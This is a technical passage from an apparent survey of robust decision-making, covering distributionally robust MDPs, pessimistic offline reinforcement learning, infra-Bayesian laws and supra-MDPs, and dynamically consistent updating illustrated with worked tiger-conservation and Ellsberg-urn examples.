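### Risk measures and regularization

Finance has a parallel theory. A *risk measure* assigns a single number to an uncertain loss, and it is *coherent* if it satisfies four conditions. A loss that is higher in every case must not get a lower number. Adding a fixed amount to the loss must add that amount to the number, and doubling the loss must double the number. The number for two combined losses must not exceed the sum of their numbers. Artzner and colleagues (1999) and Delbaen (2002) showed that, given a further continuity condition, every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

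The best-known example is *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst outcomes, up to a chosen fraction of the total. In the example above, the average over the worst half is (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. If nature can at most double each example's weight, it gives 50 percent to each of the two worst, and the average is again 2.5. A risk-averse person who is sure of the weights may therefore make the same choices as a risk-neutral person who doubts them.

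DRO is also closely related to *regularization*, which adds a penalty to the training loss to prevent overfitting. One link uses the chi-squared divergence, the average of the squared relative changes in the weights. Within a chi-squared ball of radius r, the expected loss can exceed its original average by at most √(r × variance of the losses). The losses in the example have a variance of 1.25, so a radius of 0.2 allows an increase of √0.25 = 0.5, from 1.5 to 2.0. Weights of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent produce this increase. As long as the worst-case weights stay nonnegative, robust training is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the spread of the losses.

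For a Wasserstein ball of radius r, the worst expected loss is at most the ordinary average loss plus r times the steepest rate at which the loss changes with the data. Kuhn and colleagues report that this bound is exact for logistic regression and many other linear models. If the inputs can move but the labels are fixed, the steepest rate in logistic regression is the size of the coefficient vector. Anyone who penalizes that size is therefore solving a worst-case problem.

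### Distributions over transition probabilities

A robust MDP treats every transition probability in its set alike, even if some are much more plausible than others. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) instead treats the probabilities as random quantities with an unknown distribution. The designer supplies a series of nested sets and, for each set, a minimum probability that it contains the true values. The method then evaluates each policy under the worst distribution that satisfies these bounds.

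In the tiger example, the yearly extinction probability without management was between 0.08 and 0.20. Suppose ecologists add that it lies between 0.12 and 0.14 with a probability of at least 0.9. The worst distribution then puts 90 percent of its weight on 0.14 and 10 percent on 0.20. If each year brings a new draw from this distribution, only its mean matters, which is 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.146. The lowest possible mean is 0.116, so the problem is equivalent to an ordinary robust MDP with an interval from 0.116 to 0.146. The conservationists should manage the population only if the probability exceeds about 0.152, so the extra information changes the decision from managing to doing nothing, which now has a worst-case cost of 5.68, against 5.78 for managing.

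Xu and Mannor proved that such a reduction to a single set is possible in general, which makes the problem solvable in polynomial time under mild conditions. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) extended the method to constraints on means and variances and to disjoint sets, which suit cases where the probabilities cluster around several values. Both results require the parameters of different states to be independent, which is a form of rectangularity.

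Later papers on reinforcement learning often use "distributionally robust" for an ordinary robust MDP whose sets are balls around an estimated model. Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026) use Wasserstein balls in this way in *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity*. The worst-case model changes whenever the policy does, which invalidates the usual formula for improving a policy by small steps, so they derive replacement formulas from the worst-case distributions.

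### Pessimism about logged data

In *offline* or *batch* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records because experimenting would be too slow, costly or dangerous. Suppose hospital records show that treatment A worked for 600 of 1,000 patients and treatment B for 3 of 4. B has the higher success rate, but a standard 95 percent lower confidence bound is 56 percent for A and only 14 percent for B. *Pessimistic offline learning* picks A because it judges each treatment by the worst case among the models that fit the data. An agent that could experiment might instead use the upper bounds and try B, since a wrong guess would produce new data, whereas an offline agent has no way to correct the mistake before deployment.

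Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, describe the standard way to extend this idea to an MDP. The planner estimates the transition probabilities p̂ for each state and action from the records, and allows every distribution p with

‖p − p̂‖₁ ≤ √( (2/n) · log( S · A · 2^S / δ ) )

The left-hand side is the L1 distance. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is the number of recorded transitions from the given state and action. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of these sets contain the true probabilities simultaneously. The robust value of every policy is then a lower bound on its true value. This guarantee does not depend on how the recorded actions were chosen.

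### When the set is too large to be useful

This method can fail completely when there are few data. For example, in an MDP with 20 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, 10 recorded transitions for a state and action give a radius of 2.06. Two probability distributions cannot differ by more than 2 in this measure, so the set contains every distribution and the data have no influence. If this is true for every state and action, the robust planner assumes that every action leads to the worst state. It then compares actions only by their immediate rewards and ignores any later benefits. Reducing the radius to 0.2 takes about 1,060 transitions for each state and action, or 85,000 in total. The required total grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

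Large sets also make single decisions insensitive to data. Pflug and colleagues (2012) considered investors who guard against every distribution of returns in a Wasserstein ball. As the ball's radius grows without limit, the best portfolio approaches an equal split among all assets, whatever their past returns.

With rectangular sets, even a small radius at each step can add up to a very pessimistic forecast over a long horizon. A poor statistical model makes this worse, because the designer must widen the set until it includes the true distribution, and the wider set also includes many distributions that are unlikely to occur. Infra-Bayesian agents can also be overcautious, since they use the same maximin rule.

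### Sets from Bayesian beliefs

One remedy is to use prior knowledge. Petrik and Russell first considered a *Bayesian credible region*. The planner samples transition probabilities from the posterior, the distribution of beliefs after seeing the data, and finds the smallest ball around the posterior mean that contains the true probabilities with the required posterior probability. If the prior is informative, this ball can be much smaller than the confidence region above.

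They then showed that the set does not need to contain the true distribution. The Bellman equation uses a distribution p only to compute the average value of the next state, Σ p(s′)v(s′). If the set contains one distribution for which this average is low enough, the result is a safe lower bound. If the value function v were known, one such distribution would therefore be enough, but v depends on the set. Their algorithm, RSVF, alternates between solving the robust MDP and adjusting the sets so that they are safe for all the value functions found so far. It may not terminate, in which case the planner can use credible regions instead.

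In a small simulation with five possible next states, each method had to produce lower bounds that were wrong at most 5 percent of the time. The bounds from confidence regions and credible regions were never wrong, which means they were lower than necessary. RSVF's bounds were wrong about 5 percent of the time, as intended. On a complete MDP, however, RSVF's bounds were never wrong, so they were still lower than necessary.

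A *Bayesian risk MDP* replaces the ambiguity set with a risk measure. In the version that Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, solve, the lowest achievable cost V depends on the state s and on the current posterior μ over an unknown parameter θ:

V(s, μ) = min over a of ρ_μ( E_θ[ C + γV(s′, μ′) ] )

C is the immediate cost and μ′ is the posterior after the next observation. E_θ averages over what could happen next if the parameter is θ, and the risk measure ρ_μ then summarizes how this average varies across the plausible values of θ.

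Suppose the conservationists assign 90 percent probability to an extinction risk of 0.12 without management and 10 percent to a risk of 0.20. For a decision about the coming year, a Bayesian who maximizes expected utility would use the mean, 0.128, a maximin planner would use 0.20, and a planner using CVaR over the worst half would use 0.136. As evidence accumulates, the posterior concentrates on the true value and the CVaR planner's extra caution fades, whereas a planner with a fixed ambiguity set would stay equally cautious forever.

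### One choice for nature, and models that are wrong

Another way to reduce caution is to let nature choose only once. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) studies how such "static" formulations relate to the usual game, in which nature moves at every step. *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control* (Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to an investor who does not know a stock's average growth rate. The investor has a prior over growth rates and updates it by watching the price. Nature may replace this prior with another from a ball around it, but only at the start.

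This resembles the bets on a single urn, where nature could not change the contents between draws. Here too, the Bellman equation does not hold for the less cautious model. Blanchet and colleagues instead use a dual formula like the one derived above, with the investor's expected utility at each growth rate in place of the loss. They then alternate between adjusting λ and improving a neural network that represents the policy.

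Bayesian methods have their own weakness when the statistical model is wrong. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) illustrates it with a normal distribution whose training data include 20 percent outliers. The outliers pull the posterior away from the truth, so the true distribution has a KL divergence of 0.38 from the Bayesian forecast, while a false distribution with too high a mean has a divergence of only 0.18. Any KL ball around the forecast large enough to contain the true distribution therefore also contains the false one.

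Their remedy changes both the centre of the ball and the measure of distance. They place a prior on the data distribution itself, without assuming that it belongs to the model family. For each distribution sampled from the resulting posterior, they find the closest member of the family, then average these members to get the forecast at the centre of the ball. They measure distance by *maximum mean discrepancy*, the largest difference between two distributions' averages of the same function, over a chosen class of smooth functions. The true distribution is 0.55 from the new forecast and the false one is 0.65 from it, so a ball of radius 0.6 includes the true distribution and excludes the false one.

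### Radii that change during training

The best radius may also depend on the stage of training. An agent trained with a large radius from the start sees almost only bad outcomes and may learn slowly or erratically, while a small radius gives little protection. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small KL ball and expand it towards a target radius, using the multiplier λ from the dual formula to set the pace. If more robustness would greatly reduce the agent's reward, the radius grows more slowly or shrinks, and if the reduction would be small, it grows faster. This raised returns under perturbations by an average of 24.1 percent compared with fixed or hand-designed schedules.

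The designer still has to choose the target radius, since the schedule does not determine how much robustness the agent needs. Under the update formula, the radius settles below that target whenever adding robustness still reduces performance, so the worst-case guarantee covers only the smaller ball.

### What each construction assumes about the truth

All of these methods relax the assumption that the designer knows the true distribution, but each replaces it with another one.

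| Construction | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Moment set | The true distribution has the stated moments. |
| KL ball | The true distribution is within the radius of the reference, and it gives no probability to anything the reference rules out. |
| Wasserstein ball | The true distribution is within the stated transport distance of the reference. |
| Mixture of groups | The true distribution is a mixture of the known group distributions, with weights in the allowed range. |
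| Nested sets (Xu and Mannor) | The transition probabilities follow some distribution that meets the stated bounds, independently across states. |
| Confidence regions | The environment is an MDP with known states and rewards, and the recorded transitions follow its true probabilities. |
| Credible regions and RSVF | The same holds, and the prior is accurate. |
| Bayesian risk MDP | The true parameter belongs to a known family, and the prior does not exclude it. |
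| Ball around a prior (Blanchet and colleagues) | Prices follow the assumed random process, and the right prior is within the radius of the investor's. |
| Robust Bayesian set (Dellaporta and colleagues) | The true distribution is within the radius of the robust forecast, but it need not belong to the model family. |
| Adjusted radius (Satheesh and colleagues) | The true transition probabilities are within the final radius of those in the training environment. |

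In most rows, the truth has to lie within a known distance of an estimated model. This is a weaker assumption than realizability for the estimated model alone, but the enlarged set of models still has to contain the truth or at least yield a valid bound for it. Data can justify only the part of the distance that accounts for sampling error. If hospital records come from one city and the policy will run in another, more records from the first city will shrink the confidence region without bringing it any closer to the second. The designer has to judge how different the two cities could be, because formulas for the radius don't supply that number.

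## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses and their relation to robust MDPs

Most of the ambiguity sets described so far surround an estimated model, and their size reflects how wrong the estimate might be. An infra-Bayesian agent instead uses each set to describe some part of the world that it can model, and leaves the rest unspecified.

### Why an agent cannot model its whole world

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy gave two reasons why no agent can have an exact model of a world that includes it. First, an agent that could look up a perfect prediction of its own next action could do the opposite, contradicting the prediction. Second, a learner has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the learner as a whole, and none can exactly model an environment that contains the learner. The same limit applies when two agents try to model each other. The more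 powerful agent can include the other among its hypotheses, but the less powerful one usually can't.

A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* pointed out that learning does not always require the ability to compute each hypothesis. Suppose a learner must work out which of two functions a black box computes. One gives the size of the largest group of nodes in a network that are all linked to one another, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no links between them. Both are NP-hard to compute, but the learner can tell them apart by submitting a network of ten fully linked nodes, for which the first function gives 10 and the second gives 1. Kosoy replied that such cases are rare outside contrived examples. A designer would need a hypothesis class that people can write down, that a computer can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description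 of the universe. She considered this combination extremely implausible, though she did not prove it impossible.

### A rule for every second bit

Kosoy's simplest example is an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule. The odd bits may be impossible for any computer program to generate. A person would soon give up on predicting them but would still predict the even ones correctly.

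A Bayesian learner cannot ignore the odd bits, because each of its hypotheses assigns probabilities to the whole sequence. Suppose a learner gives a prior probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the even bits are all 0 and the odd bits are fair coin tosses. It divides the other half among "exception" hypotheses, giving exception k a probability of 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Under exception k, the odd bits are all 1 and the even bits are all 0 except the k-th even bit, which is 1.

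Now suppose that the odd bits, which could be anything, all turn out to be 1. After n pairs and one more odd bit, the data have refuted the first n exceptions. The others have a combined weight of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, half of which belongs to exception n + 1. The coin hypothesis has lost half its weight at every odd bit and is down to 1/2ⁿ⁺². The learner's probability that the next even bit breaks the rule is therefore

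(1/2ⁿ⁺²) / (1/2ⁿ⁺² + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹) = 1/3

for every n. The learner never improves, although it started by giving even odds to a hypothesis with the right rule for the even bits. That hypothesis also covers the odd bits, and it loses weight for predicting them badly.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) describes an agent that falls into a similar trap when it acts. Its observations spell out a message in Morse code that promises a large reward if it keeps choosing a low-reward action for a while. The reward never comes, but a new message follows with a new promise. If the agent's prior gives truthful messages much more weight than any other explanation of the code, the agent can keep complying for a substantial part of its life.

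Both failures depend on the prior. If exception k instead has prior probability 1/(2k(k + 1)), the probability the learner assigns to a violation is below 1/(n + 2), so it falls towards zero as n grows.

### What Solomonoff induction can learn

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, uses a prior of this gentler kind over everything a computer could generate. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. Writing down the number k takes at most about 2 log k bits, so the weight of exception k falls roughly as 1/k² or more slowly. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universally reliable if its forecasts eventually converge to the correct bits on all computable patterns. But a sequence is not computable if its odd bits follow no computable rule, so universal reliability does not establish whether Solomonoff's predictor learns the even bits.

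*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that if a computable rule correctly determines some of the bits, the predictor's probability for the correct value of those bits converges to 1, whatever the other bits are. For the proof, let M(x) be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, and m(x) the weight of those that print x and halt. A computer given the rule can run any program and stop it at the first violation. This turns every program that follows x with a forbidden bit into one that prints x and halts, so the total weight of such programs is at most a constant times m(x). Along any infinite sequence, m(x)/M(x) tends to zero, so the forbidden bit's share of the probability does too.

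The theorem requires a normalized predictor, which rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 so that they sum to 1. Without this step, some probability goes to programs that never produce another bit. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence in which each even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, yet the probability that the unnormalized predictor assigns to the correct value of these bits does not converge to 1.

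The claim about m(x)/M(x) came from an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) could not find a public version of it and gave a different proof in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, which also bounds the errors. The sum of the squared errors on the bits that the rule determines is finite, so the errors go to zero, but the bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the program for the rule. The plain sum of the errors can grow without limit, nearly as fast as log N over N bits. Errors of 1/(n + 2), as in the example above, behave the same way. For rules that classify inputs within a fixed time limit, such as telling black-and-white films from colour ones, the bound on the sum of squares grows only as k³ for a program of k bits, apart from logarithmic factors.

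It remains open whether ordinary Solomonoff induction succeeds when the even bits are random, for example 0 with probability 2/3. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved that a more powerful predictor does succeed. This predictor's programs can query a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about the output probabilities of other programs, including those that use the oracle. The oracle may answer randomly when any definite answer would create a contradiction.

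With this oracle, a hypothesis can copy the predictor's own forecasts. Kusum starts with a partial rule that restricts the probability of a 1 to an interval at each step, which can be the whole range from 0 to 1 if the rule does not apply. To complete the rule, Kusum takes the predictor's own forecast and moves it to the nearest point of the interval. The completed hypothesis has some weight in the predictor's prior, so the predictor cannot do much worse than it for long. If dₜ is the distance from the forecast to the interval at step t, then

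2 · E[ Σₜ dₜ² ] ≤ (K + C) ln 2

where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the intervals and C is a constant. The bound holds for every source of data that obeys the rule, computable or not.

A Bayesian predictor can therefore learn partial rules if its hypothesis class is rich enough, but no computer can run either of these predictors exactly. Kosoy argues that this undermines the usual appeal to a simple universe, because a universe that a program could generate could not contain Solomonoff induction. A version with limited computation would have to assume that the whole world is simple and easy to compute, which she called "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity" on AXRP. She instead assumes only that the world has some simple, easily computed properties that an agent can exploit.

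### Laws

In infra-Bayesianism, a rule that predicts only some of the observations can be a hypothesis. For example, the rule that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0 is represented by the set of all distributions under which those bits are certain to be 0. The odd-numbered bits can have any distribution, including an uncomputable one. No sequence of odd-numbered bits can refute this hypothesis, because the set always includes a distribution that makes that sequence certain.

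When an agent acts, the probabilities of what it observes also depend on its policy. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, or *law*, therefore assigns to each policy π a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over histories. The value of a policy under a law is its worst expected reward:

V(π, Λ) = min over P in Λ(π) of E_P[reward]

The simplest way to construct a law is from a set of environments. Each environment, combined with π, gives one distribution over histories, and Λ(π) is the smallest credal set that contains all these distributions. If the set has only one environment, the law is an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis. More general laws can describe environments that predict the agent's policy, as in Newcomb's problem. They can also replace distributions with a-measures, which help the agent update consistently.

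*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the first post of the original 2020 series, presents the theory as an extension of imprecise probability, the established study of sets of distributions. Kosoy said on the AXRP podcast that infra-Bayesianism's main novelty was to connect that field with reinforcement learning.

### Supra-MDPs

A law covers every possible policy, so an agent needs a compact way to represent it, such as a *supra-MDP*. This is a decision process with states, actions, a cost L(s, a), a discount factor γ and, for each state and action, a credal set T(s, a) of distributions over next states. At every step nature, which infra-Bayesian texts call Murphy, picks any member of T(s, a), and its choice may depend on the entire history. Each complete strategy for nature is an environment, and together these environments generate the supra-MDP's law.

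If the agent observes the state, and there are finitely many states and actions, this is an (s, a)-rectangular robust MDP, because nature chooses separately for each state and action. With each cost counted as a negative reward, the robust Bellman equation therefore gives the lowest cost that the agent can guarantee from each state, and robust value iteration solves it. The tiger calculation is an example of both the equation and the algorithm.

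| Robust MDPs | Infra-Bayesianism |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity set P(s, a) | Credal set T(s, a) |
| Nature | Murphy |
| Nature's strategy | Copolicy |
| (s, a)-rectangular robust MDP | Supra-MDP with observed states |
| Set of models that need not be rectangular | Law generated by a set of environments |

Supra-MDPs and robust MDPs can differ in two ways that do not affect the result. Some robust MDPs have non-convex ambiguity sets, and some require nature to choose once and keep to its choices, while Murphy can vary them. As explained earlier, neither difference changes the worst case of a policy that depends only on the current state. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory posts, shows that supra-MDPs with discounted costs always have an optimal policy of this kind, and also describes supra-MDPs as games against nature. Both the optimality result and the game description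 had appeared in work on robust planning by 2005.

The equivalence fails when the agent cannot observe the state. The repeated bets on a single urn, whose set of models is not rectangular, still form a supra-MDP, but its state is hidden. That state is the number of black balls, which nature picks at the start and which never changes. Any law generated by a set of environments can be described this way. Laws therefore include the less cautious sets that the robust Bellman equation cannot handle, but planning with those sets is no easier. Li's proof that planning is NP-hard with only two transition kernels also applies to laws generated by two environments.

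### Many partial hypotheses at once

The equations are the same, but the sets have different meanings. A confidence region shrinks towards a point as more data arrive, whereas the set for the odd bits stays the same however many bits the agent sees, because its width reflects what the law does not specify.

A robust planner also usually has one ambiguity set, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent starts with many laws and has to find out which ones hold. Several can be true together. For example, if all even bits are 0, a law that requires only every fourth bit to be 0 is also true, but less useful. The agent should eventually do about as well as the most informative true law allows.

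If the agent has prior weights w₁, w₂ and so on for its laws, it chooses the policy π that maximizes

Σᵢ wᵢ · V(π, Λᵢ)

An infra-Bayesian agent averages over the laws, as a Bayesian would, and takes the worst case only within each one. Its policy is also the maximin choice for a single combined set, which contains every average, using the prior weights, of one distribution from each law. The agent is therefore still a maximin planner, but the combined set is usually not rectangular.

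A prior over laws assigns them exact probabilities, which may seem odd in a theory motivated by doubts about exact probabilities. Kosoy suggests starting with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but is too hard to compute, then replacing each hypothesis with a law that contains it and is easier to compute. Each law takes the weight of the hypothesis it replaces. An agent needs no prior if its designer instead requires low regret under every law in the class, which is how Kosoy and Appel state their regret bounds.

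### Merging states

Removing detail from a large MDP is one way to obtain a useful law. In the tiger example, suppose a full model includes how well the groups of tigers are connected. Without management, the yearly probability of extinction is 0.20 when connectivity is 25 percent and 0.08 when it is 50 percent. A planner who does not want to model connectivity can merge these two states into one state, "extant".

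In general, the planner chooses which states to merge. For each merged state and action, T contains the next-state distributions of all the original states in it, expressed in terms of merged states, along with every mixture of those distributions. For the tigers, the two extinction probabilities become the interval from 0.08 to 0.20, as in the earlier example. Merging can reduce a model with 20 yes-or-no features from 1,048,576 states to 8 by keeping only three of the features.

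If merged states have the same costs, any upper bound on a policy's cost in the supra-MDP also holds in the full MDP, because after any history the true distribution over the next merged state is a mixture of distributions in the set. For example, suppose the two connectivity levels start out equally likely and never change. The probability of extinction in the first unmanaged year is 0.14. If the tigers survive five years, the higher connectivity becomes more likely, and the yearly probability of extinction falls to about 0.12. An MDP with fixed transition probabilities and only the states "extant" and "extinct" cannot reproduce this dependence on history, but the supra-MDP includes it as one of nature's possible strategies.

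The disadvantage of merging the two levels is extra caution. The planner always manages the tigers, even if connectivity is permanently at 50 percent and doing nothing would be cheaper.

### Is worst-case planning paranoid?

An infra-Bayesian agent takes the worst case only within each law. Kosoy made this point in reply to a reader who objected that, in the worst case, a person might have a fatal stroke in the next few seconds, yet nobody chooses plans by how well they do in that event. One of the laws can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and an agent that learns this law will plan accordingly, assuming the worst only about what it cannot learn.

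Very pessimistic laws also have little influence on an agent's choice. Suppose an agent gives equal weight to two laws. The first restricts nothing, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0. The second makes strokes rare, and under it saving for old age is worth 0.9 and spending everything is worth 0.2. The overall values are 0.45 and 0.10, so the agent saves, as it would under the second law alone. If the first law still allowed some small pleasure, such as saying goodbye to friends, it would influence the decision only by as much as that pleasure is worth.

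The same reader noted that a worst case over the agent's hypotheses gives no guarantee if the truth lies outside all of them. The reply does not remove this difficulty. The agent needs a law that is both true and informative, because a law that restricts nothing always contains the truth but gives no useful guarantee.

### The hot stove

Matolcsi raises a problem that arises when the world is better for the agent than its laws suggest. For example, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, but it has no law about anything else, so it expects the rest of the world to be as bad as possible. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. Under its law, nature would never allow this much good luck just to trick it into touching the stove. The agent has no plan for this situation and might touch the stove.

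Kosoy replied with an example that makes the problem precise. In every round, the agent sees either a good observation, which carries no loss, or a bad one, which carries a loss of 1. It also chooses between a harmless action and a harmful one, such as touching the stove, which adds a loss of 0.1. The law does not restrict the observations. If the agent never touches the stove, its worst case is a bad observation every round, for a loss of 1 per round. An agent that touches the stove after every good observation, but never after a bad one, has the same worst case, because it loses only 0.1 in a good round. Both policies are therefore optimal under the maximin rule, even though the second needlessly loses 0.1 whenever the observation is good.

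A law that explains most of the good luck prevents this. Matolcsi considers an environment where the observation is bad exactly when the round number is square-free, meaning not divisible by any square larger than 1. Suppose the agent has no law for this pattern but has one under which every round divisible by 4 or 9 is good. Under that law, nature could make 66.7 percent of rounds bad, while the square-free pattern makes 60.8 percent bad. With Kosoy's loss values, nature gives up only 0.059 per round by following the pattern, and it gains 0.1 per round if the pattern makes the agent touch the stove. A policy with this weakness therefore has regret under the law, so an agent that learns the law well cannot have the weakness. It remains unclear which laws would be detailed enough to explain most good luck in realistic environments and still fit inside an agent.

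One proposed repair is a law under which the stove always burns and everything else causes at most a certain loss on average. Matolcsi argues that no averaging period works. If the period is fixed, for example by requiring at least 10 good observations in every 100 rounds, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations will violate every such law, again leaving the agent without guidance.

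If the average covers the agent's whole life, the law must depend on the discount factor γ, because that life effectively lasts about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. This conflicts with the definition of learnability, which requires the regret under each fixed law to approach zero as γ approaches 1. Suppose one law has the stove burn the agent for half of its effective lifetime and then turn everything it touches to gold. Testing this law takes half a lifetime, however long the agent lives. If the gold came after 1,000 burns instead, a sufficiently patient agent could test the law with negligible loss.

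Kosoy first responded that the agent touches the stove to explore, much as early chemists did things that may have looked stupid at the time. Matolcsi answered that this agent has already explored the stove many times, and that a change in the weather shouldn't cancel what it learned. Kosoy agreed that low regret alone does not rule out touching the stove. She expected natural learning algorithms to avoid it anyway, because they pick a plausible law and follow a sensible optimal policy for it.

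Kosoy also suggested a stricter requirement to exclude the behaviour, which keeps only policies that remain optimal when the law includes a little noise. If each observation has a small probability ε of being good whatever nature does, an agent that touches the stove after good observations loses an extra 0.1ε per round, so only never touching it remains optimal. But several laws can be true at once, and a more specific one might allow the harmful action to cause good observations. Touching the stove could then be optimal even with noise, and there may be no single policy that is optimal for both laws. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a sufficiently rich prior may have to touch the stove from time to time, because it can never rule out every way that doing so might help.

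## Updating on evidence without breaking earlier plans

The maximin scores described so far rank whole policies before the agent has seen anything. A long-lived agent cannot work out its response to every possible history in advance, so it has to revise its beliefs as evidence arrives and then choose again. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it still prefers its original plan after the evidence arrives. Bayes' rule ensures this for an agent with a single probability distribution, but an agent that applies the rule to every member of a set of distributions can abandon a good plan because of evidence it had already considered when making the plan.

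### Evidence midway through a bet

The example is again Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, the agent receives 1. If not, the agent bets on red or black and receives 1 for a correct guess.

Judged in advance, a plan to bet on black is the same as the earlier bet on "black or yellow", which guarantees 2/3. A plan to bet on red is the same as a bet on "red or yellow", which guarantees only 1/3, so black is the maximin choice.

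Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If a distribution gave black a probability b between 0 and 2/3, Bayes' rule changes that probability to b/(1/3 + b). This also ranges from 0 to 2/3, so the probability of red ranges from 1/3 to 1. A bet on black now guarantees 0 and a bet on red guarantees 1/3, so the agent switches to red.

The agent switches because the yellow balls had hedged the bet on black. Whenever nature removes a black ball, it adds a yellow one, which pays just as well. Once the agent knows that the drawn ball is not yellow, the yellow balls no longer offset the risk of too few black balls.

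The reversal still happens with a narrower set. If the urn holds between 27 and 33 black balls, black is still the better plan in advance. After the news, red guarantees slightly more (30/63 ≈ 0.476) than black (27/57 ≈ 0.474), so the agent still switches.

An agent that foresees its own switch would rather not hear the news. With the full set, it can count on 2/3 if it has to bet on black or red before hearing the news, but only on 1/3 if it hears the news and then follows its new preference. It would give up almost 1/3 to stay ignorant. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) point out in *Updating preferences with multiple priors* that information is guaranteed to have nonnegative value only for a dynamically consistent agent.

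### Enlarging the set until plan and action agree

One repair is to change the agent's initial beliefs. In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) consider an agent that follows the maximin rule at every stage and cares only about what can still happen. They prove that this agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is rectangular and it applies Bayes' rule to every member. Rectangularity here depends on the order in which information arrives. The set must allow any probability for the next piece of news to be combined with any beliefs that could follow it, even if the two come from different members.

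The urn's original set does not allow this. The probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow" each range from 1/3 to 1, but the two are linked. If the urn has no yellow balls, it must have 60 black ones, so red has a probability of 1/3. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one removes this link. Nature can then set both probabilities to 1, as if all 90 balls were red, or both to 1/3, which gives red a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

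With this larger set, the plan to bet on black guarantees 0 in advance and the plan to bet on red guarantees 1/3. These are the same scores as after the news, so the agent plans to bet on red and does so. But the larger set ignores the fact that black and yellow together make up 2/3 of the balls, so the agent gives up a plan that pays off on 60 of the 90 balls, whatever the mix of black and yellow, for one that may pay off on only 30.

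Epstein and Schneider worked through this example with b between 1/6 and 1/2. The original guarantees were 1/2 for red and 2/3 for black. Their enlarged set leaves red at 1/2 but lowers black to 4/9, which reverses the ranking. They concluded that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in such settings, though not in most models economists use.

They also distinguish the models an agent considers possible from the set that represents its preferences, which also reflects how it plans. An agent can therefore use the larger set without believing that the urn might contain 90 red balls. This makes the beliefs less strange, but the agent still turns down the safer plan. The set also has to change with what the agent expects to learn. If it were first to learn whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular.

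### Storing the value of the excluded branch

The infra-Bayesian update keeps the original set and stays with black. It does so by recording what each distribution had promised in the branch that the evidence excludes. The basic object is an *a-measure*, short for affine measure, which is a pair (m, k). The first part, m, is a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor, so its weights need not sum to 1. The second part, k, is a constant. Neither the scale factor nor k can be negative. If f(s) is the payoff in state s, between 0 and 1, the a-measure gives f the value

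m(f) + k = Σₛ m(s) f(s) + k

An *infradistribution* H is a suitable set of a-measures, which scores f by its lowest value:

E_H(f) = min over (m, k) in H of [ m(f) + k ]

The set must be nonempty, closed and convex. It must also be normalized, so that a payoff of 0 in every state scores 0 and a payoff of 1 in every state scores 1. The full definition also requires a continuity condition and adds to the set every element that could never lower a score, so that two sets with identical scores count as one infradistribution. Some of the added elements have negative weights, but they never determine a score. A credal set is the special case in which every m sums to 1 and every k is 0 before those elements are added.

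Suppose the agent learns that an event L has happened, and let g(s) be the payoff it would have received in a state s outside L. The update first deletes the weights outside L from each a-measure and adds their contribution to the constant:

(m, k) → ( m restricted to L, k + Σ m(s) g(s) )

The sum runs over the states outside L. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that this step is linear, so a program only has to apply it to the corners of the set. For the urn, L is "not yellow", g(yellow) = 1, and the set has two corners, one with no black balls and one with 60.

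| Black balls | Weight of red | Weight of black | Stored constant | Value of betting on black | Value of betting on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 60 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Lowest value | | | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Under the distribution with no black balls, a bet on black cannot win now, but that distribution also gave the highest expected payoff from yellow, and the constant keeps that payoff in the score. Each bet therefore scores the same as it did in advance, and the agent bets on black.

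The second step restores the normalization by subtracting a number from every score and dividing by another. The complete update is

E_{H|L}(f) = [ E_H(f on L, g elsewhere) − E_H(0 on L, g elsewhere) ] / [ E_H(1 on L, g elsewhere) − E_H(0 on L, g elsewhere) ]

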